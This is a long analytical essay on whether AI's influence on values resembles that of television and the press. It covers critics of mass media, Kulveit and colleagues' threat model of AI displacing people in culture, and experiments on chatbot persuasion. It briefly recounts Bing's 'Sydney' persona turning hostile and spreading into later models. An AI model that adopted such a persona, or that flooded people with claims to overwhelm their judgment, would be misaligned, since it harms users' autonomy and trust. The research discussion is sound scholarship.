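The argument from precedent assumes that the value changes caused by television, radio and the press were mostly good. Critics who reject this assumption can accept that AI resembles these media and count the resemblance against it. Anyone who has insisted on the resemblance can then defend AI only by defending the earlier media. A more cautious critic holds that nobody knows whether the earlier changes were good on balance, in which case the precedent supports neither side.

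### The culture industry

Theodor Adorno and Max Horkheimer, German philosophers who had fled the Nazis to the United States, made the best-known attack on radio and cinema. Studios and broadcasters said they gave the public what it wanted. In *The Culture Industry*, Adorno and Horkheimer (1944) replied that the industry had produced those wants itself, so the public's approval was "a part of the system and not an excuse for it".

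They describe a circle in which work leaves people tired, so they look for amusement that demands no effort. Studios supply formulaic films, in which anyone can tell from the opening who will be rewarded or punished. After enough of these films, audiences know what to expect and react automatically. Producers then distrust any script that doesn't resemble a bestseller, and they point to the box office as proof of what people want. The industry "submits to the vote which it has itself inspired". A wider choice of films doesn't break the circle, because market researchers sort consumers by income and studios offer each group its own version of much the same thing.

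This complaint is mainly about process and power, because the companies that shape what people want also profit by satisfying those wants. If it is right, the fact that a Brazilian woman is content with two children is no evidence that Globo did her any good.

Adorno and Horkheimer offer almost no evidence about audiences and infer what films do to people from the films themselves. Their argument is also hard to disprove, because they count people's enjoyment as a product of the industry and add that people who see through advertisements buy the goods anyway. Later evidence can test one of their claims, that mass entertainment excludes anything new and reconciles people to the lives they have. This claim fits fairly well with the evidence from Italy, where children who grew up with Berlusconi's channels took less interest in politics as adults, but badly with the evidence from Brazil, where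 formulaic soap operas helped change how families lived.

Adorno and Horkheimer preferred the telephone to the radio because a caller could answer back and a listener could not. A chatbot user can also answer back, so this part of their criticism seems not to apply to AI, although the user is talking to a company's product rather than to another person. Their main objection, that the film industry shaped the tastes it claimed to serve, applies even more directly to AI if companies train chatbots on users' ratings. Those ratings would partly reflect tastes that earlier chatbots had formed, so they would not prove that a company leaves people in control, just as box office sales do not prove it of a film studio.

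### Cultural imperialism and its critics

Herbert Schiller, an American media scholar, objected chiefly to who owned the media. Tomlinson (1991), in *Cultural Imperialism*, summarises a 1979 paper in which Schiller argued that rich capitalist countries dominate the world economy and that their multinational corporations need markets in poorer countries. He said Western media create those markets by teaching viewers to want branded goods and to see capitalism as the road to development. Schiller saw no point in measuring the effect of any single programme, because he thought the effects built up gradually and showed in a society's whole way of life.

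Ariel Dorfman and Armand Mattelart examined individual Disney comics in *How to Read Donald Duck*, which they wrote in Chile in 1971 under a socialist government. They found adventurers taking treasure from poor countries whose inhabitants behaved like children. They argued that portraying Uncle Scrooge as a lonely, eccentric miser hid the organised power of capitalists. Other critics have read Scrooge as a mockery of money-worship, a parody of the capitalist entrepreneur, or a study of how people deceive and destroy themselves.

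Tomlinson objects that a comic has no cultural effect until somebody reads it, and that ordinary readers may not see in it what a critic sees. He finds the same mistake in attacks on *Dallas*, the soap opera about rich Texans that a French culture minister called a symbol of American cultural imperialism. A Dutch viewer who opposed capitalism told the researcher Ien Ang that she loved *Dallas* because it was too exaggerated to have anything to do with real capitalists.

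Elihu Katz and Tamar Liebes made a more systematic study, showing an episode of *Dallas* to 50 groups of three couples. The groups were made up of Israeli Arabs, Russian immigrants to Israel, Moroccan Jews, kibbutz members and Americans in Los Angeles. In the episode, Sue Ellen leaves her husband and takes her baby to the house of her former lover and his father. One Arab group agreed that she had gone to her own father's house. A Moroccan Jewish man, appalled that nobody could tell who the baby's father was, said the series had taught him how lucky he was to be Jewish. Many viewers shared the characters' interest in money, but Tomlinson points out that they need not have learned it from the series.

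These studies refute the idea that viewers simply absorb the values of a foreign programme, but they don't show that viewers' values stay the same. Each group talked for about an hour after a single episode, so a slow change over ten years would not have shown up. Tomlinson also concedes that taking part in a study may have made people more critical than they were at home. And someone can disapprove of every character in a serial and still get used to the size of their families. Researchers who followed places in India and Brazil over several years did find changes.

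Tomlinson's reply also weakens the argument from precedent, which defends AI on the grounds that television had a powerful effect on values and did no harm. If audiences interpret what they watch to fit the values they already have, there is less reason to accuse television of domination, but it is also a poorer example of a technology that changes values.

In a later essay for BBVA OpenMind, Tomlinson writes that very few serious critics still regard globalisation as nothing more than cultural imperialism. He draws on a 2009 study by Pippa Norris and Ronald Inglehart, which used surveys from 93 countries and concluded that "firewalls" such as poverty and low levels of foreign trade limit the influence of imported media on national cultures. This is not very reassuring, because a country loses those firewalls as it grows richer and trades more. *Cultural imperialism and resistance in media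 theory and literary theory* (1997) reports that Schiller still defended the thesis despite criticism.

His complaint is about who held the power, and it only partly fits the Brazilian case, because Globo was a Brazilian company. A critic could still object that a network in Rio de Janeiro changed family life in distant villages that had no say in its programmes. But Tomlinson warns Western critics against romanticising tradition on other people's behalf, since people without clean water may think modern life worth the cultural risk.

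Applied to AI, Schiller's complaint is an argument for local ownership. If a Nigerian company built a chatbot for Nigerians, his complaint would lose much of its force, but Adorno and Horkheimer's would not. Local ownership might matter more for chatbots than it did for television, because television viewers could protect their values by misunderstanding what they watched. The Arab group could go on believing that Sue Ellen had gone to her father because the television couldn't correct them, whereas a chatbot would probably have told them where she had gone if they had asked.

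### Lewis on power over later generations

C. S. Lewis thought that changing the owners would not solve the problem, because public ownership would still leave a government with power over its people. In *The Abolition of Man*, Lewis (1944) considers the aeroplane, the wireless and the contraceptive, which people regard as victories over nature. Those who sell or control such things can withhold them from others. They can also be used against people, as when aeroplanes drop bombs and the wireless carries propaganda. By using contraceptives, the living decide whether later generations exist and, if they practise selective breeding, what those generations are like. Lewis concludes that "Man's power over Nature" is really the power of some people over others, with nature as the instrument.

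He then argues that human power doesn't simply grow from one century to the next, because each generation shapes the one after it and, by rebelling against tradition, undoes part of what earlier generations intended. If one generation could use eugenics and a perfected psychology to make its descendants whatever it pleased, everyone born later would be weaker. Even if they had better machines, their ancestors would have already decided how they would use them.

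Parents and teachers have always formed the young, but Lewis thinks the new conditioning would differ in two ways. Its techniques would work, whereas real children had mostly defeated the plans of educational theorists. More importantly, earlier teachers believed in a moral order they had not invented, which Lewis calls the *Tao*, and they taught children rules that they were bound by themselves. The people he calls Conditioners would instead treat conscience as something to manufacture. They couldn't ask their own conscience which kind to produce, because they would also have to decide whether to keep that kind. Lewis thinks they would end up following their impulses.

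This complaint is about who has the power to change values and how they use it. Lewis says the people under the Conditioners need not be unhappy, and he doesn't claim that radio had already produced such rulers. His example from his own day is a school textbook which taught that calling a waterfall "sublime" only describes the speaker's feelings. A boy doing his English homework absorbs the assumption that values are merely feelings. Ten years later he has forgotten where he got it, but it leads him to take sides in a controversy he has never recognised as one. Lewis suspects the textbook's authors hardly knew what they were doing. Globo's influence on family size was a similar by-product.

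The contraceptive is the weakest of Lewis's three examples. He calls the power it gives over future people "paradoxical", because the people it affects never exist. He also leaves out that without contraception, a wife depends on her husband and on luck, and that a pill she controls gives her more say over whether she has children. People who have eight children also decide for later generations without asking them. Even so, *(Re)Forming Protestant Reproductive Ethics in Light of Lewis's Abolition of Man* (2026) takes his argument as a touchstone for rethinking Protestant views of birth control.

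Lewis's test for AI would be whether the people who shape a chatbot's values consider themselves bound by those values. Miguel Sabido, who took the morals of his Mexican serials from the country's constitution, does fairly well by this test. A company that gave its chatbot whichever values kept customers subscribing would do badly, even if the customers were delighted. Readers who don't believe in an objective moral order can still apply a weaker test by asking whether the company's managers would want the chatbot to influence their own children in the same way.

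### Hanson's cultural drift

Hanson, whose history of human values supports the first step of the argument from precedent, thinks that the recent part of that history has gone badly, judging by its results over centuries. In the blog post *Our Big Oops*, he argues that cultures evolve by natural selection. People copy one another's habits, and cultures whose habits help them survive and multiply replace the others. This process keeps harmful habits in check only if there are many different cultures, harmful habits have serious consequences, and neither the environment nor the cultures themselves change too fast.

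Hanson thinks the world met these conditions in 1700. It had hundreds of thousands of peasant cultures, many close to starvation, and a culture that adopted a harmful custom soon lost out to its neighbours. The world's population took about a thousand years to double. Today the world economy doubles in less than twenty years, and elites everywhere share much the same norms. Activists change those norms for reasons that have little to do with survival, and rich, peaceful societies rarely collapse because of their mistakes. Hanson compares the result to driving too fast on a winding road that the driver can barely see. He exempts technology and business methods, because people can still try those out individually. He worries about norms that everyone enforces on everyone else, such as how long to study or how much attention parents owe a child.

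Falling fertility is Hanson's main evidence. A population needs roughly 2.1 children per woman to replace itself. The 2022 census put Brazil's rate at about 1.55, and India's is now about 1.9. In *How Weak Is Cultural Evolution?*, Hanson writes that healthy species don't decline in times of plenty. He lists nine possible causes of the fall in fertility, including contraception, the prestige of freedom and long education, and modern media, which show high-status lives in detail and so raise people's expectations.

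In *Robin Hanson on Cultural Evolution and Cultural Drift*, Hanson told the podcaster Ivan that a shrinking population would nearly stop innovation, and that religious groups with large families would eventually inherit the world. There are about 400,000 Amish, and if their number keeps doubling every 20 years, there will be about 410 million in 200 years and 6.6 billion in 280. The larger figure requires fourteen doublings in a row, which assumes that the Amish don't start leaving at a higher rate or having smaller families. A commenter on the forum post *Trying to understand Hanson's Cultural Drift argument* doubts that the general decline will last long enough for such groups to take over within two centuries.

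Hanson's evidence that cultures now correct their mistakes more slowly is thin. He asked five language models how much faster a healthy process of cultural evolution would correct mistakes. The median answer, about 5.5 times, is an informed guess at best. Television also plays only a small part in the argument, since the Globo network accounted for little of Brazil's fall in fertility.

A "maladaptive" culture is one that will leave fewer heirs, which doesn't make it bad. Hanson connects the two by arguing that people who want anything they value to last need a culture that lasts. He thinks things such as democracy, gender equality and open inquiry might disappear with this one. He doesn't argue that women were better off before, and someone can welcome their new freedoms while fearing that societies with those freedoms will shrink. The forum post points out that this fear depends on already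 valuing what would be lost. Survival is also a poor test of how well a culture treats its members, since cultures in which husbands beat their wives have lasted for centuries.

By Hanson's reasoning, AI would make drift worse if it led people everywhere to adopt the same norms, because even less variety would remain. But he does not oppose AI, and told Ivan that AI systems could inherit many things from humanity and that people should try to influence which ones. He is therefore more hopeful about AI than most of its critics, although he is more pessimistic about recent cultural change than most admirers of television.

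### Whether smaller families are progress

Hanson's argument depends on how many children are born, while defenders of the change care more about who made the decision. They see smaller families as progress where women gained control over a choice that was once left to husbands, relatives or accident, but not where women want children and can't afford them. In Brazil, women stopped having children at a younger age, which is consistent with a gain in control, but the figures would look the same if husbands had decided to stop.

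Surveys of what people want give more direct evidence. For *State of World Population 2025*, the United Nations' population agency (UNFPA) and the polling company YouGov surveyed 14,000 adults in 14 countries, from South Korea, where fertility is extremely low, to Nigeria, where it is high. People most often wanted two children. Among adults of reproductive age, 11 per cent expected to have fewer children than they wanted and 7 per cent expected more.

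UNFPA concludes that the real crisis is people's lack of control over whether and when they have children, whatever the birth rate. UN News (2025) reported that economic barriers were the most common obstacle, named by 39 per cent, and that young people were not rejecting parenthood. These findings count against blaming low fertility on values alone. Hanson could answer that the cost of a child depends partly on what parents think a child needs, which is a matter of culture.

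The survey gives less support to the idea that most people are having far fewer children than they want. If everyone who expected to miss their target missed it by one child, granting all their wishes would add 11 children for every hundred adults and take away 7, a gain of only four. The true gap could be larger, because some people will miss by more than one child and others are too optimistic. A total for 14 very different countries may also hide large shortfalls in some of them. Still, these answers suggest that people now mostly want small families.

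Population Connection, in *The "real fertility crisis"?*, complains that journalists focused on people with too few children and neglected what it considers the more serious problem, women's lack of control over their own bodies. The group, formerly called Zero Population Growth, has long campaigned for smaller families, but the survey gives its complaint some support. According to GMA News, 32 per cent of women had had an unintended pregnancy, while 23 per cent of respondents had at some point wanted a child and been unable to have one. A soap opera that encouraged women to refuse unwanted pregnancies would have helped the first group, but one that made parenthood seem to require an expensive way of life could have harmed the second.

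Adorno and Horkheimer would not accept any of these figures as an answer, because surveys take people's wants as given. People may most often want two children partly because television made two look normal. A better test would be to show people how their wishes had changed and what had probably changed them, then ask whether they still wanted the same thing. Broadcasters could not have done this for individual viewers, but a chatbot company could do it for users who agreed to let it keep their conversations. Someone outside the company would have to ask the questions.

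## The view that AI differs in kind because it can replace people in making culture

Adorno, Schiller and Hanson blame different things for the state of modern culture, but all three describe a culture that people make for other people. Kulveit and colleagues argue that AI could replace people in making it. If they are right, television is a poor guide to AI, whether or not television's influence was progress.

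### Why ideas have needed people

Kulveit and colleagues count beliefs, customs and values as culture, along with art and media. Like Hanson, they think culture evolves by a kind of natural selection, in which ideas compete and the ones people keep repeating survive.

1. An idea can't spread by itself. Someone has to think of it, find it worth repeating and pass it on.
2. This dependence on people favours ideas that help them. A good recipe or a fair way of settling quarrels spreads partly because the villagers who use it do well.
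3. It also limits the harm a bad idea can do. An idea that ruins its followers runs out of followers, often because their community loses out to others.
4. Earlier technologies left the dependence in place. Printing spread ideas faster and cameras gave people new ways to express them, but people still made the books and films, chose among them and passed them on.
5. AI may be able to take over each of these roles. An idea could then spread without doing anybody any good, and it could ruin people without running out of carriers.

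The Shakers, an American religious sect, illustrate the third step. They forbade sex even in marriage, so they could grow only by converting outsiders or adopting children. They had several thousand members in the mid-nineteenth century and have only a handful today. If AI systems could write the sermons, argue with doubters and teach the doctrine to other AI systems, the doctrine could keep spreading even if no Shakers were left.

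This replacement could happen without anyone planning it, because people have reasons to choose an AI companion that is endlessly patient or an AI-generated song that costs almost nothing. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to become harder to refuse as more of social life takes place through it. Sahoo distinguishes three roles that people could lose: producing stories, songs and images, choosing what reaches an audience, and being the friend or adviser who helps someone work out what she thinks. Sahoo considers the loss of human friends and advisers the most serious.

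Kulveit and colleagues give an early example of culture that machines help to transmit. In 2023 Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes called itself Sydney, and its replies became moody, defensive or hostile. Users posted the conversations, journalists wrote about them, and the texts ended up in the training data of later models. Models from other companies now reproduce the same personality after a few lines of prompting. But Sydney spread mainly because people found it entertaining, so its spread still depended on people.

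### Relative and absolute disempowerment

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two degrees of loss. In *relative disempowerment*, human culture flourishes but no longer has much influence on the wider culture. They compare this to the position of many Indigenous peoples in North America, who have better tools than ever for making traditional art and closer ties between tribes, yet remain marginal in the states they live in. AI might make most of the films and lessons that people enjoy, while human artists serve niche markets or write to suit the AI systems that determine what gets attention. Kulveit and colleagues do not think this would obviously be bad in itself, but people would be less able to steer their culture away from harmful ideas.

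*Absolute disempowerment* could take two forms. Culture might become too fast-moving and strange for people to understand or benefit from. Or it might harm them, with AI systems spreading ideologies that treat people as a resource. Until now, even the most destructive ideology has needed enough living followers to keep it going.

The Indigenous comparison makes relative disempowerment look worse than it may be. Much of what seems wrong about Indigenous peoples' position comes from their loss of land to conquest and settlement. Icelanders are also marginal in world culture, but few people would call them disempowered, because they run Iceland. Being outnumbered is a serious loss mainly when the majority also makes the decisions that govern people's lives. So Kulveit and colleagues' claim about culture depends partly on their separate claims that AI will take over work and government.

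### What television's record can show

On Kulveit and colleagues' account, the history of the media cannot show what would happen if ideas no longer depended on people, because they still did when television, radio and the press were new. In Brazil, for example, Globo's writers lived in the society they wrote for, viewers decided which characters to admire, and couples who copied the small families on screen had to live with the results.

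The bad precedents, such as RTLM's broadcasts in Rwanda and Nazi radio, also needed human speakers, listeners and killers, and that did not prevent genocide. Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge such cases and claim only that dependence on people has limited how long and how far a destructive system could go. Culture without that limit could still be better than television if the AI systems producing it had good values, but Globo's record would not be evidence for that.

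### How strong the check was

The check never protected people very well. Chinese families bound their daughters' feet for nearly a thousand years, crippling many of them. Like wife-beating, the custom did not ruin the communities that kept it, and parents believed it helped a girl to marry. It ended because reformers campaigned against it. Kulveit and colleagues concede that the protection was imperfect and say that long-lived harmful customs usually bring some compensating benefit. If the check disappeared, people would lose a defence against the most ruinous ideas, but little protection against ordinary cruelty.

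Competition between communities also works as a check only if the communities are fairly separate. Zhong, Eisenmann and colleagues (2026), in *Group Selection as a Safeguard Against AI Substitution*, built a computer model of this. In each generation, simulated people try to copy the most skilled person they can find:

*new skill = skill of the best person − usual shortfall + luck*

Some people let AI do most of the work, which reduces the usual shortfall but makes everyone's results more alike. Others only take advice from AI, so their results fall further short on average but vary more.

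Suppose, for illustration, that the usual shortfall without AI is 3 points and the spread of luck is 1. In one version of the model, relying on AI halves both, while taking advice cuts the shortfall by a fifth and the spread by a twentieth. In a group of a thousand, people who rely on AI then end up on average 1.2 points below the person they copied, and people who take advice end up 1.9 points below. But the best of the thousand ends up only 2.2 points above the previous best if everyone relies on AI, compared with 4.7 points if everyone only takes advice. Since the next generation copies the best person, the group that takes advice soon overtakes the other.

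If everyone mixes freely, however, people who rely on AI can copy the best advice-takers and still do better on average, so their habit takes over. With a population of 1,000 in three groups, advice-taking won when 85 per cent of encounters were inside a group and lost when there were no groups. With other settings, the share had to exceed 90 per cent. Zhong and colleagues modelled skills rather than values, and they say the model lacks strong empirical support. It still illustrates the general point that a habit which is good for the group but bad for the individual needs fairly closed groups to survive.

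Hanson complains that few groups today are that closed. If he is right, competition between communities was already a weak check when Globo was broadcasting, and Brazil's experience is more relevant to AI than Kulveit and colleagues allow. But even with television, an idea still spread only if individual people took it up.

### How much AI makes and how much of it people take in

AI now writes a large part of new text. The marketing firm Graphite classified a sample of English-language web articles and found that 49.9 per cent of those published in the first quarter of 2026 were written mainly by AI. According to Axios' *AI hasn't overtaken human writers online* (2026), the share reached 35.9 per cent within a year of ChatGPT's release in November 2022 but has stayed at around half since early 2025.

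Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026) examined webpages of every kind and age for the Pew Research Center report *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* In July 2026, 10 per cent of all the pages showed signs of AI authorship, and over a third of those published since ChatGPT's release did. The detection tool flagged only about 1 per cent of commercial pages from before ChatGPT, so false positives probably account for little of either figure.

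Readers are less likely to come across AI-written articles. The Greek newspaper To Vima reports Graphite's finding that people wrote 86 per cent of the articles Google ranks highest and 82 per cent of those that ChatGPT and Perplexity cite.

The gap between production and consumption is widest in music. Deezer's *AI music has surpassed 50% of new music uploads* (2026) reports that the French streaming service received about 90,000 AI-generated tracks a day in June, more than half of all new music at the peak. *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (Wendel, 2026) reports that such tracks account for only 1 to 3 per cent of plays on Deezer. In 2025, up to 85 per cent of those plays were fraudulent, typically bots playing songs to collect royalties. If that still holds, plays of AI music by real people could make up as little as 0.15 to 0.45 per cent of all plays.

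Part of the reason is that Deezer leaves AI tracks out of its recommendations. Taste may be another reason. Michigan Public's *AI music is flooding streaming platforms* (2026) describes a survey by the data company Luminate in which interest in AI music fell between May and November, as some people who had liked the idea turned against it.

*Measured from the feed* (2026) estimates that eight services produce about 6.2 billion AI videos a year, more than half of them from Grok Imagine. Nobody knows how many of these people watch, but some AI videos have very large audiences. RTTNews' *Study Finds Over 20% Of Videos Shown To New YouTube Users* reports that the video-editing company Kapwing found 278 popular channels that showed only low-quality AI material and had more than 63 billion views in total. Kapwing's *The TikTok AI Slop Report* found that such material made up 59 per cent of the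 videos TikTok served to a new account. The Next Web's *Nearly 60% of TikTok videos shown to new users are AI slop* cautions that Kapwing has a commercial interest in videos made by people and that its staff judged by eye which videos to count.

Sahoo proposes measuring human influence on culture partly by the share of popular works that people made, weighted by the attention each work gets. By that measure, music on Deezer is still at least 97 per cent human, while the videos TikTok shows a new user would score at most 41 per cent. Because a new account has no viewing history, TikTok's figure mainly reflects the company's system. Deezer's figure also depends on the company's decision to keep AI tracks out of recommendations, so neither figure measures only what people prefer.

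### Whether people still do the choosing

Even so, people can ignore what a company recommends, and they remain the audience for nearly all of this material. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) points out that people also select among AI algorithms, for example when they leave one chatbot for another. As long as songs, stories and chatbots must please people to succeed, machines cannot carry on culture entirely by themselves.

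But people don't always know what they are choosing. Wendel (2026), in *Deezer-Ipsos Survey*, reports that 74 per cent of streaming users thought they had no fully AI-generated music in their playlists. Among more than 53,000 people who joined Deezer from other services in October 2026, 57 per cent had at least one such track. The two figures come from different groups, and one track in a large collection means little. Not knowing would also matter less to Kulveit and colleagues' argument than to someone who cares how tastes change, because a song still depends on people liking it even if they don't know that AI made it.

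A more serious problem is that the old check involved people learning from living by an idea, or from watching others do so, as well as choosing what was pleasant. An AI system that could test thousands of messages a day might find very appealing ones long before anyone knew what living by them was like. Kulveit and colleagues count this speed as a separate danger, which would exist even if people did all the choosing.

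Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that Kulveit and colleagues describe a society that slides towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition, with feedback that makes the problem worse but none that slows it down. Deezer, which labels AI music and plans to let users remove it from their search results, is a small example of the opposition they leave out. Deezer is only one company, though, and Kulveit and colleagues expect those who resist to lose out to competitors who don't. Still, whether AI replaces people in making culture will depend partly on what people put up with, as well as on what AI can do.

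### Whether broadcasting had already replaced most people

A sceptic can object that most people lost their part in making culture long ago. A family that once sang in the evening could listen to the radio instead, and a few writers at Globo supplied stories for much of Brazil. If television left only a tiny minority making culture, replacing that minority with AI may look like a small further change.

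Broadcasting largely replaced people's own songs and stories, but it replaced people much less in the rest of culture. Brazilian parents still chose their children's names, even when they took them from a soap opera, and neighbours still argued about how a husband should behave. Broadcasting also still relied on people to write its stories, and those writers had grown up in the same society and had their own views about how women should live.

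The objection is therefore strongest against worries about AI music and films, and weakest against worries about AI friends and advisers. A soap opera gave a woman something to discuss with her sister, but a chatbot can replace the sister in that discussion. Bestvater and colleagues report that 24 per cent of American adults say they use chatbots every day. That figure includes all uses, from finding recipes to talking about heartbreak, and doesn't show how many human conversations chatbots displaced. The number of displaced conversations would be a better indication of the kind of loss Kulveit and colleagues fear than the number of AI tracks on a streaming service.

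### The claim that nothing like this has happened before

Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno (2026) discuss these private consultations in *The social consequences of AI delegation*. They use "delegation" to mean basing an important decision on an AI system's answer with little checking or independent thought. They admit that nobody has yet shown this to be widespread. But chatbots reflect values that their makers put there, deliberately or not, and users may absorb those values while believing they are getting neutral information. When a few developers nudge a whole population's values in this way, Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno write, the influence "has no clear precedent and no established governance framework".

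National broadcasters are a precedent for a few people nudging a population's values. The BBC had a monopoly on British television until 1955, and John Reith, its first director-general, openly wanted broadcasting to improve the public. In Rwanda, the present government has used state radio to weaken people's attachment to ethnic groups, apparently with success. Broadcasters also worked under licences and other rules, though these were imperfect in Brazil.

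Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno themselves compare AI to the printing press, which shaped what people thought and so what was worth printing next. They say that AI differs in its speed, its scale and how hard its influence is to see. The comparison favours their point about speed, because print took generations to influence opinion. Broadcasting has worked faster. Indian women's answers about wife-beating shifted within months of cable television's arrival, and Nazi radio seems to have gained votes in five weeks. Scale alone does not set AI apart from the television network Globo either.

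The privacy of conversations with AI is a better reason to call it new. No broadcaster could answer a woman who asked whether she should leave her husband. Priests, doctors and friends could, but they weren't all accountable to the same few companies. The closest precedent may be the Catholic confessional, where priests gave private advice according to a doctrine set in Rome. But there were thousands of priests, and each could soften or ignore the doctrine. AI could combine central control with private advice without relying on human intermediaries. The claim that AI has no clear precedent is therefore too strong if it means that a few people can nudge values, but more plausible if it means that they no longer need other people to do it.

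### Which changes the argument covers

The women who talked to the imaginary chatbot would still decide for themselves how many children to have. If small families made them unhappy, their daughters would see that and might choose differently. Kulveit and colleagues' argument therefore gives no reason to call this change in what they want disempowering, though the chatbot's methods or its owner's aims might give one. The same is true of the shifts in moral judgment in Teng and colleagues' experiment.

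Sharma and colleagues, who rated individual conversations, likewise distinguish the losses they looked for from the more permanent, structural loss that Kulveit and colleagues describe. As people lose their roles in the economy and culture, they have fewer ways to act on their values, however authentic those values are. Sharma and colleagues expect people to compete first with teams of humans and AI assistants, and later with AI systems acting alone.

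The argument could later apply to a change that began among human users. Suppose that, two generations later, AI tutors teach most children what to admire, AI companions are most adults' closest friends, and AI systems write nearly all new stories, partly by imitating one another. An ideal of childlessness could then persist even if most people who lived by it regretted it, because neither their regret nor their falling numbers would stop the tutors and companions from recommending it.

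## Whether tailoring and conversation give AI a new kind of power

The tutors and companions in that future would tailor what they said to each person and respond to that person's replies. Chatbots can already do both of these things, which no soap opera could. Many people think this alone makes television a poor precedent, because tailored conversation may change people in ways that a broadcast cannot.

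If AI differs from older media only in degree, a chatbot does what a leaflet or a film does, but more of it. Its advantage should then disappear when researchers hold it to the same limits as those media, and a broadcaster could in principle match it by adding facts or repetition. If the difference is one of kind, the advantage would remain under equal limits, or it would grow sharply as the chatbot had more information about the user, or AI would change something that broadcasts do not.

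A difference of degree can still matter morally, but a critic who relies on one has to say how large it is. Experiments now give some idea of that, at least for short encounters.

### What a conversation adds to a message

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest of these experiments, in which chatbots tried to persuade 76,977 British adults about political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after. Some read a 200-word message written by an AI model instead of talking to it. The messages moved opinions by about 7 points and the conversations by about 10. A conversation with GPT-4o changed opinions 41 per cent more than its message did, and a conversation with GPT-4.5 changed them 52 per cent more.

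A static text therefore had roughly two thirds of the effect of a chatbot that could respond to the reader. Part of the remaining third may come from length, since a nine-minute conversation usually contains more than 200 words.

The researchers also gave the chatbots different strategies. The best was to supply facts and evidence, which moved opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 when the only instruction was to be as persuasive as possible. Two strategies that depend more on the listener did worse than that basic instruction: moral reframing, which puts an argument in terms of the listener's values, and deep canvassing, which draws people out about their experiences. If conversation were powerful because it responds to the individual, these strategies should have done well.

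*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) compared chatbots with short videos, a format closer to television. Some Americans watched a video of 30 to 60 seconds in which a person argued that illegal immigrants should be eligible for lower, in-state college fees. Others discussed the proposal with a chatbot that argued the same side. The video raised support by 13.5 percentage points and the chatbot by 20.3, about one and a half times as much. The gap was wider on the minimum wage, where the video raised support by 5.9 points and the chatbot by 13.6, but the video figure came from an earlier study with different participants, and the researchers had to adjust it.

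The chatbots typically wrote 614 words in these conversations, several times what a speaker can say in a minute, so here, too, the chatbot could say more to make its case. But the quantity of information may not fully explain how persuasive the chatbots were. When Chen and colleagues told GPT-4.1 to rely on information, it became less persuasive, while other models became slightly more so.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct test of whether AI's power to persuade is different in degree or in kind. The researchers recruited 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, and paid them to prepare. The debaters and AI systems each tried to change strangers' minds in typed conversations, and the AI systems were more persuasive. Many of the debaters came back after about eight hours of coaching, during which they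 could practise against the AI and see what it would have said in their place, but they still lost by 4.1 points.

The AI normally answered in less than a second with about 294 words, while a debater took a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers made the AI write short messages at human speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The number of checkable claims it made per conversation fell from about 37 to 12. Participants also felt less understood by the slower AI, but their ratings of how much they had learned and how strong its arguments were fell more.

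The difference between AI and earlier persuaders looks like one of degree. In one experiment, an AI given as much time and space as a good human debater was about as persuasive. The people in that comparison could also reply, so the experiment does not rule out that conversation itself persuades better than broadcasting. But conversation is much older than AI, and few people think it is disempowering.

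However, participants could hardly tell true claims from false ones, and the two kinds were about equally persuasive. Someone who receives 37 claims in a quarter of an hour cannot check them all, and may not have time to think of objections. A person who holds the process standard could object that this overwhelms people's judgment, but she would have to make the same objection to a television programme that did it.

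AI may be cheaper, which would be another difference of degree. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025) estimates that changing one voter's mind costs $48 to $74 with a chatbot and $100 with traditional campaigning, though traditional campaigns can still reach large numbers of people more easily.

### How much of the effect lasts

A shift in opinion must last to count as a value change. In the 2025 experiments, between 36 and 42 per cent of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. In the study with the debaters, the AI's effect fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 among people who answered again five to ten months later. The human persuaders' effect fell from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero.

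Hackenburg and colleagues also measured behavior by giving participants a £1 bonus and letting them donate any part of it to Save the Children. Compared with people who had chatted about something unrelated, those who had talked to an AI fundraiser gave about 21 pence more, and those who had talked to a professional canvasser gave about 7 pence more. About four and a half months later, the researchers gave participants another chance to donate, and neither conversation made a detectable difference.

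The remaining 1.9 points are still notable for a single conversation. Ten conversations might have a substantial lasting effect if their remaining effects added up. Nobody has shown that they add up, and people may respond less to an argument they have already heard several times.

### What knowing the user adds

Tailoring has a much smaller effect than people commonly believe. In the 2025 experiments, researchers tested three methods: telling the chatbot the participant's opinion and reasons, training it on conversations that included personal details, and having a second model pick the reply most likely to persuade that person. A conversation moved opinions by about 10 points. Personalisation added 0.43 points on average, and no method added more than one.

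Tailoring can even make an AI less persuasive. For *Personalized to Persuade*, Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang (2026) invented a city that was planning a flood barrier. Their 407 participants read that experts recommended setting money aside for the project's risks, then talked to an assistant that argued against the experts. The assistant gave everyone the same arguments, but it tailored them to some people's jobs, studies or hobbies, used a warmer style with praise and emojis for others, and did both for a third group. The plain version, given to the remaining participants, was the most persuasive. Tailoring and warmth each made the assistant less persuasive when used alone, but the version that combined them was about as persuasive as the plain one. In every version, most people who had approved the experts' budget rejected it after the conversation.

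The assistant announced its tailoring with phrases like "Let me explain it based on your background", so a subtler method might work better. Results from other studies conflict. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale* (2026) tested appeals for donations and found that personalised ones raised more than generic ones in one study but not in another, while appeals tailored to the wrong sort of person did worst. Yazan and colleagues also cite an experiment in which GPT-4 used personal information to out-argue human opponents. In another series of experiments they describe, personalisation looked like the best strategy, but the difference was no longer significant once the researchers added a group that did not receive it.

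These studies had little research to build on. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) found only one earlier study that had explicitly included personalisation in AI persuasion.

*Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, tested whether a chatbot's knowledge of a person takes time to have an effect. For five days, 992 people talked to a chatbot about their relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day. One group's chatbot remembered the earlier conversations, another's had a summary of a long questionnaire about the person, and the third's had no information about the person. As the days went by, people felt closer to the chatbot and found it more competent and useful. These feelings grew at much the same rate in all three groups, so repeated exposure seems to have mattered more than personalisation.

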